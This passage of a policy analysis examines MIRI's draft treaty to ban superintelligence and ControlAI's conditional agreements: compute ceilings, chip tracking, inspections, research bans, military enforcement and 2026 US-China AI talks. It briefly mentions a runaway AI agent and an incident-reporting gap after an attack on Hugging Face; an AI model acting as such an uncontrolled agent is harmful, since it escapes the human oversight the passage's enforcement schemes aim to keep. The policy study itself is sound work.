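The ceiling of 10^24 operations is a tenth of the one in the American superintelligence bill, and DeepSeek used more than three times as many to train V3. A university that wanted to train a model just under the ceiling would have to show the inspectors all its code and data and use only techniques on an approved list. But the group that fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on medical notes could continue its work without telling anyone, whereas the American bill's pause would stop it.

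Scher and colleagues chose a low compute ceiling because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would need. They also want to stop development before anyone builds an AGI that could automate AI research, so their agreement would ban this most important kind of AGI as well as superintelligence. The agreement could last for decades. Conditions for ending it might include a many-year record of solving problems in alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

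The draft also restricts four kinds of research:

- better methods for training general-purpose models
- methods for training a model across many scattered sites
- better ways to manufacture AI chips
- faster or more efficient chip designs

The technical body would decide which of this work to prohibit and which to allow under supervision. Governments would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing the prohibited work. Research on a particular application, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal if it didn't advance general abilities.

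### Responses to a breach

A country that suspected a violation could request a challenge inspection. If the council approved, the suspected country would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in. No country would have to accept more than 20 of these inspections a year.

MIRI modelled its inspection procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention but made inspections harder to approve. Under the convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote against it. The MIRI draft requires consensus to approve an inspection, so the United States or China could apparently block one of its own sites. Even under the convention's stronger rule, no country requested a challenge inspection in the first 25 years.

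The last resort is force. If sanctions and diplomacy failed, or in an emergency, any member with credible evidence could sabotage a project by cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb the data centre. The attacking country would judge the evidence itself, but it would have to publish its reasons and stop once the threat was gone. The other members would promise not to retaliate, and the council would review the attack afterwards.

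Scher and colleagues cite the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent. But Iran had no nuclear weapons, whereas a strike on a data centre in China or the United States could start a nuclear war. Each country may therefore doubt that the other would carry out a threat to strike.

A member could leave the agreement with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters. Other members could still attack it if it later worked on superintelligence. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

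### ControlAI's conditional agreements

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in around six months. To avoid this, Leahy and Alfour's *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, published by ControlAI, proposes agreements that take effect only once a critical mass of countries has joined. A country could sign early without falling behind, because it would give up nothing until its rivals did too. This would greatly weaken the usual argument for racing, which is that a rival would continue.

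ControlAI would still like each country to ban superintelligence immediately. The condition applies to "precursors", such as computing power and today's AI models, which also have military and economic uses.

Leahy and Alfour don't specify which countries would make up the critical mass. Developers could move to countries left off a short list, but with a long list, a single country could keep the agreement from taking effect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, can't take effect until 44 named states ratify it, and the United States and China never have. An AI agreement could require only those two countries to ratify it, but Scher and colleagues think that without worldwide enforcement, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

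ControlAI opposes a ban on new American data centres, although data centres are a precursor too. Leahy and Alfour argue that companies would get around it by using their existing data centres, building abroad or finding more efficient methods. Foreign developers would also be free to continue. On efficiency, they cite an estimate by Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher. OpenAI may have spent about $43,000 training GPT-2, an early language model, and an equivalent now costs about $73 to train. Cheaper chips explain part of that fall, so it overstates the improvement in methods.

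A ban on data centre construction would not stop superintelligence, but it might delay it, because developers would have fewer chips for their largest training runs. President Trump could also make it harder to build abroad. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he has announced penalties for companies that try to build data centres outside the United States.

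### What inspectors can count

Inspectors would start at the factories. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest patterns. Two or three companies make most of the fast memory that AI chips need. Inspectors could therefore record most new chips at the factory and track them to a registered site. China's chip industry is smaller but growing, so its factories would have to admit inspectors too.

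Finding the chips that companies and governments already own would be harder. Under MIRI's draft, each country would have 120 days to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. It would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before anyone moved chips. Owners would keep ownership of their chips, but those with small clusters might have to move them to a monitored data centre and use them remotely.

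The table shows why large clusters are both the most dangerous and the easiest to find. The times and detection judgements come from Scher and colleagues, and the power figures assume 700 watts per chip.

| H100 chips | Power for the chips alone | Time to reach 10^24 operations | How easily inspectors could find them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 70 megawatts | 3 hours | Easily |
| 10,000 | 7 megawatts | 28 hours | Probably fairly easily |
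| 1,000 | 700 kilowatts | 12 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 70 kilowatts | 117 days | Difficult below about this size |
| 16 | 11 kilowatts | 2 years | With great difficulty |
| 1 | 0.7 kilowatts | 32 years | Countries would not have to register it |

These times assume very efficient training. At the slower rate in earlier examples, each run would take about two and a half times as long.

Satellites can identify a site with more than 10,000 chips by its size, substation and heat. Some factories, such as aluminium smelters, use as much electricity, so inspectors might visit them to check that nobody had converted them into data centres. But 16 chips need only about as much power as a fast home charger for an electric car. To find a cluster that small, the authorities would need sales records, interviews with technicians, informants and sting operations against smugglers. Scher and colleagues think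 smugglers have probably already taken 100,000 to 1 million H100s into China.

The timetable also has a gap. The draft sets a 120-day deadline for every covered cluster, but according to one of its appendices, the authorities will probably need until the second year to find the smallest ones. A hidden cluster of 50 chips could finish a run at the 10^24 ceiling in about eight months.

Once inspectors have found the chips, they have to check what the chips are doing. With the methods of 2025, chips that train a model together must exchange far more data than chips that run a finished one. Inspectors could therefore install slow cables that allow a model to answer questions but make large-scale training impractical. They could also watch the chips with tamper-proof cameras, measure their power use, and repeat a sample of the owner's declared computations to see whether the results match. If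 inspectors still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

Devices built into the chips could eventually do some of this work remotely. Scher and colleagues accept an estimate that secure versions would take two to five years to develop.

Slow cables would work less well against reinforcement learning, which needs less communication between machines. The draft also largely assumes that running an existing model is safe. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought it was not obvious that existing models could speed up work on superintelligence much. That judgement is now out of date or soon will be, given how many bugs from OpenAI's own experiments GPT-6 Astra could fix. If models can do a lot of AI research, inspectors will have to examine what the models are working on, which is far more intrusive than checking whether chips are being used for training.

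### Why research is harder to check than training

As explained in the section on compute thresholds, a ceiling on training has to keep falling as methods improve, so inspectors would need to find smaller and smaller clusters. If efficiency triples each year, the rate MIRI's draft uses, one chip could do what 16 do now after about two and a half years. If it improves twentyfold a year, the centre of MIRI's later forecast, that would take about 11 months. Some improvements also arrive suddenly. By one estimate in the draft, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold by itself.

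Scher and colleagues say they dislike the idea of banning research, but they want a ban because without one, inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers.

A limit on large training runs would be easier to enforce than a ban on research. A large run needs thousands of chips and a lot of electricity for weeks, and inspectors can check its size against a numerical limit. But a researcher can work out a better training method on paper and test it on one chip. Research also has no unit for measuring a breach, so officials would have to decide whether an idea "significantly" increases a model's capabilities, and Chinese and American officials could disagree in good faith.

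Inspectors would therefore have to monitor technical staff. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 of them, of whom a few hundred may be essential. Officials would interview these people and keep track of where they work. American and Chinese auditors would also work inside organisations that might return to forbidden research.

Inspectors could also detect forbidden research when someone used it in a training run. They could read the code for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, and an unfamiliar method would suggest that somebody had broken the rules. But a researcher could test new ideas in runs below 10^22 operations without showing anyone the code.

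This would probably catch an organised programme at a big company. It would be much less effective against a few researchers with ordinary computers, as Scher and colleagues concede.

### Whether countries would cheat

Each country would worry that the other was running a secret project. Scher and colleagues answer that a large project needs many people, any of whom might report it. Their draft would protect informants from punishment and offer them and their families asylum abroad. But informants can be slow to come forward. The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people and ran for about 15 years before a defector exposed it in 1989. The draft also allows lighter inspections at sensitive military sites, where a government would be most likely to hide a project.

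Inspections don't have to be perfect for an agreement to be worthwhile. In the earlier example with invented numbers, racing had an expected value of 0.63 and stopping alone had a value of 0.45. Suppose a joint halt is worth 0.8, and there is a probability c that the rival secretly continues. The honest country is then in the same position as if it had stopped alone. The expected value of signing is:

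J = (1 − c) × 0.8 + c × 0.45

This is better than racing if the chance of successful cheating is below about 49%. If the country thinks a rival's victory would be as bad as a catastrophe, racing is worth 0.56 and stopping alone is worth nothing, so the chance has to be below 30%. But if the country values a joint halt at only 0.6, it should not sign even if inspections are perfect. An official who expects enormous benefits and little danger from superintelligence might value a halt that low.

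### Whether a country could break out quickly

The draft lets countries keep their chips, and even make more, so that people can go on using existing AI. A government that expelled the inspectors could start training immediately. On MIRI's assumptions about efficiency, a million H100s could complete a run of 10^27 operations in about 12 days, which leaves very little time for sanctions.

Scher and colleagues are optimistic that good monitoring and a willingness to act would be enough. They also suggest several stronger measures:

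- The council could limit how many chips the world makes each year.
- The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's clusters.
- Countries could keep important chips in a third country, which could confiscate them.
- Governments could destroy the chips and the factories, so that rebuilding might take a decade or more.

Switches seem the most effective of these if countries want to keep using AI. But a hostile government could use them to cripple a rival's economy, and hackers might learn to trigger them. Destroying the chips would be safer, but people would lose most of the benefits of the AI they already use.

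### Surveillance and the power of the enforcers

Monitoring of researchers could spread well beyond the 5,000 people at the leading companies. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and the main chip and hardware companies employ roughly a million. Scher and colleagues suggest monitoring chip companies instead of their employees, because a small group can't build a chip factory on its own. The ban on publishing and teaching would also run into the American constitutional problems described earlier, and a treaty can't override the First Amendment.

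*Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, a page on the website for the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that governments already ban dangerous technologies, such as chemical weapons, without becoming totalitarian. It adds that enforcement need not intrude on ordinary people if governments act while AI development still requires huge numbers of chips. This is plausible for the limits on training but less convincing for the research ban, since a government could repurpose a list of AI researchers and the power to question them.

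Another worry is that the agreement would give the United States and China too much power, since other countries could obtain AI chips only by joining and accepting rules that those two control. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because a successful developer of superintelligence might put unrivalled power in the hands of perhaps one to ten people. This reply is persuasive only to someone who expects superintelligence fairly soon. Others would consider that danger too speculative to justify the concentration of power the agreement itself would create.

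### Lost benefits

A halt would also deprive people of whatever better models might have achieved in medicine, science and the economy. Scher and colleagues accept that it would impose costs on industry and financial markets, and that the United States would give up its lead. To reduce the loss, they would let people keep using existing models and exempt areas such as self-driving cars and medical technology, in some cases even from the 10^24 ceiling.

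The exemptions would not preserve all the benefits of AI. Officials might forbid a better training method for a drug-discovery model because it could also improve a general-purpose one. General-purpose models may also be the best tools for research, in which case a list of approved applications would miss much of the benefit.

The main reply is that even a 10% chance of human extinction would outweigh these losses. Someone who puts the chance at one in a million, or expects advanced AI to prevent other catastrophes, could reasonably reach the opposite conclusion.

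### Slowing down without stopping

Some people in the industry would rather slow development than ban it. Employees of AI companies argued for a slowdown in an open letter in July 2026. In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to ANI, he proposed coordinating the pace of progress across the industry and cooperating globally, in addition to the embedded evaluators described earlier. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that companies need to pace the frontier.

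Miotti, ControlAI's founder, argues in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that slowing down "would do nothing to mitigate the extinction threat". This claim is too strong. Suppose companies would build superintelligence in four years, but safety researchers need six to learn how to control it. A one-year delay would not help, but a three-year delay could prevent a disaster. Scher and colleagues also want a ban, yet they accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially.

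The two sides differ mainly over what should happen while the danger is uncertain. A ban would make developers wait until someone showed that superintelligence was safe, while pacing would let them continue more slowly unless someone showed that it was unsafe.

A modest slowdown might not achieve much. In the earlier example of a compute ceiling, a hundredfold increase in effective compute took 1.9 years without a limit. If companies doubled the size of their largest training runs each year rather than quadrupling it, the same increase would take 2.6 years, less than nine months longer.

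Pacing would be much less burdensome than a ban and would not require governments to monitor researchers. But each company would still need to know how much compute its competitors were using. Competitors that agree to slow down together might also break antitrust law, and an agreement among American companies would not bind Chinese ones.

### What the United States and China have agreed

MIRI's draft outlines a possible step-by-step route to a ban. The United States and China would begin with joint declarations, then open secure channels between officials and notify each other of large training runs. They would negotiate limits and test inspections only after that. The two countries have so far taken a few of the early steps.

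At a summit in Washington that ended on 25 September 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the name doesn't mean that the two countries are discussing a ban on ASI. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China calls it a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and says it respects the American wording.

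An incident channel between the United States and China could stop either government from mistaking a runaway AI agent for a deliberate attack. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the China specialist Paul Triolo says both governments would first need to require companies to report serious incidents to them. The United States has no general federal requirement to do so. Companies also can't report incidents promptly unless they know what their systems are doing, and OpenAI did not know this during the attack on Hugging Face.

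Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's state-run Global Times reported in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) that Xi called for more coordination on AI safety and for AI to remain under human control. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to some advanced chips, and China objected.

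The next day Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI, but according to WGCU he did not say what these would be or when the countries would negotiate them. Bessent also said the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that neither government included this in a written statement. It also quotes Trump opposing "any form of globalist regulation", which would presumably include MIRI's technical body.

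It is unclear whether officials have held a separate session of the dialogue since September. Neither government has publicly offered to limit its own training, register its chips or admit the other's inspectors. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told reporters before the Shenzhen meeting that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the two leaders are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.
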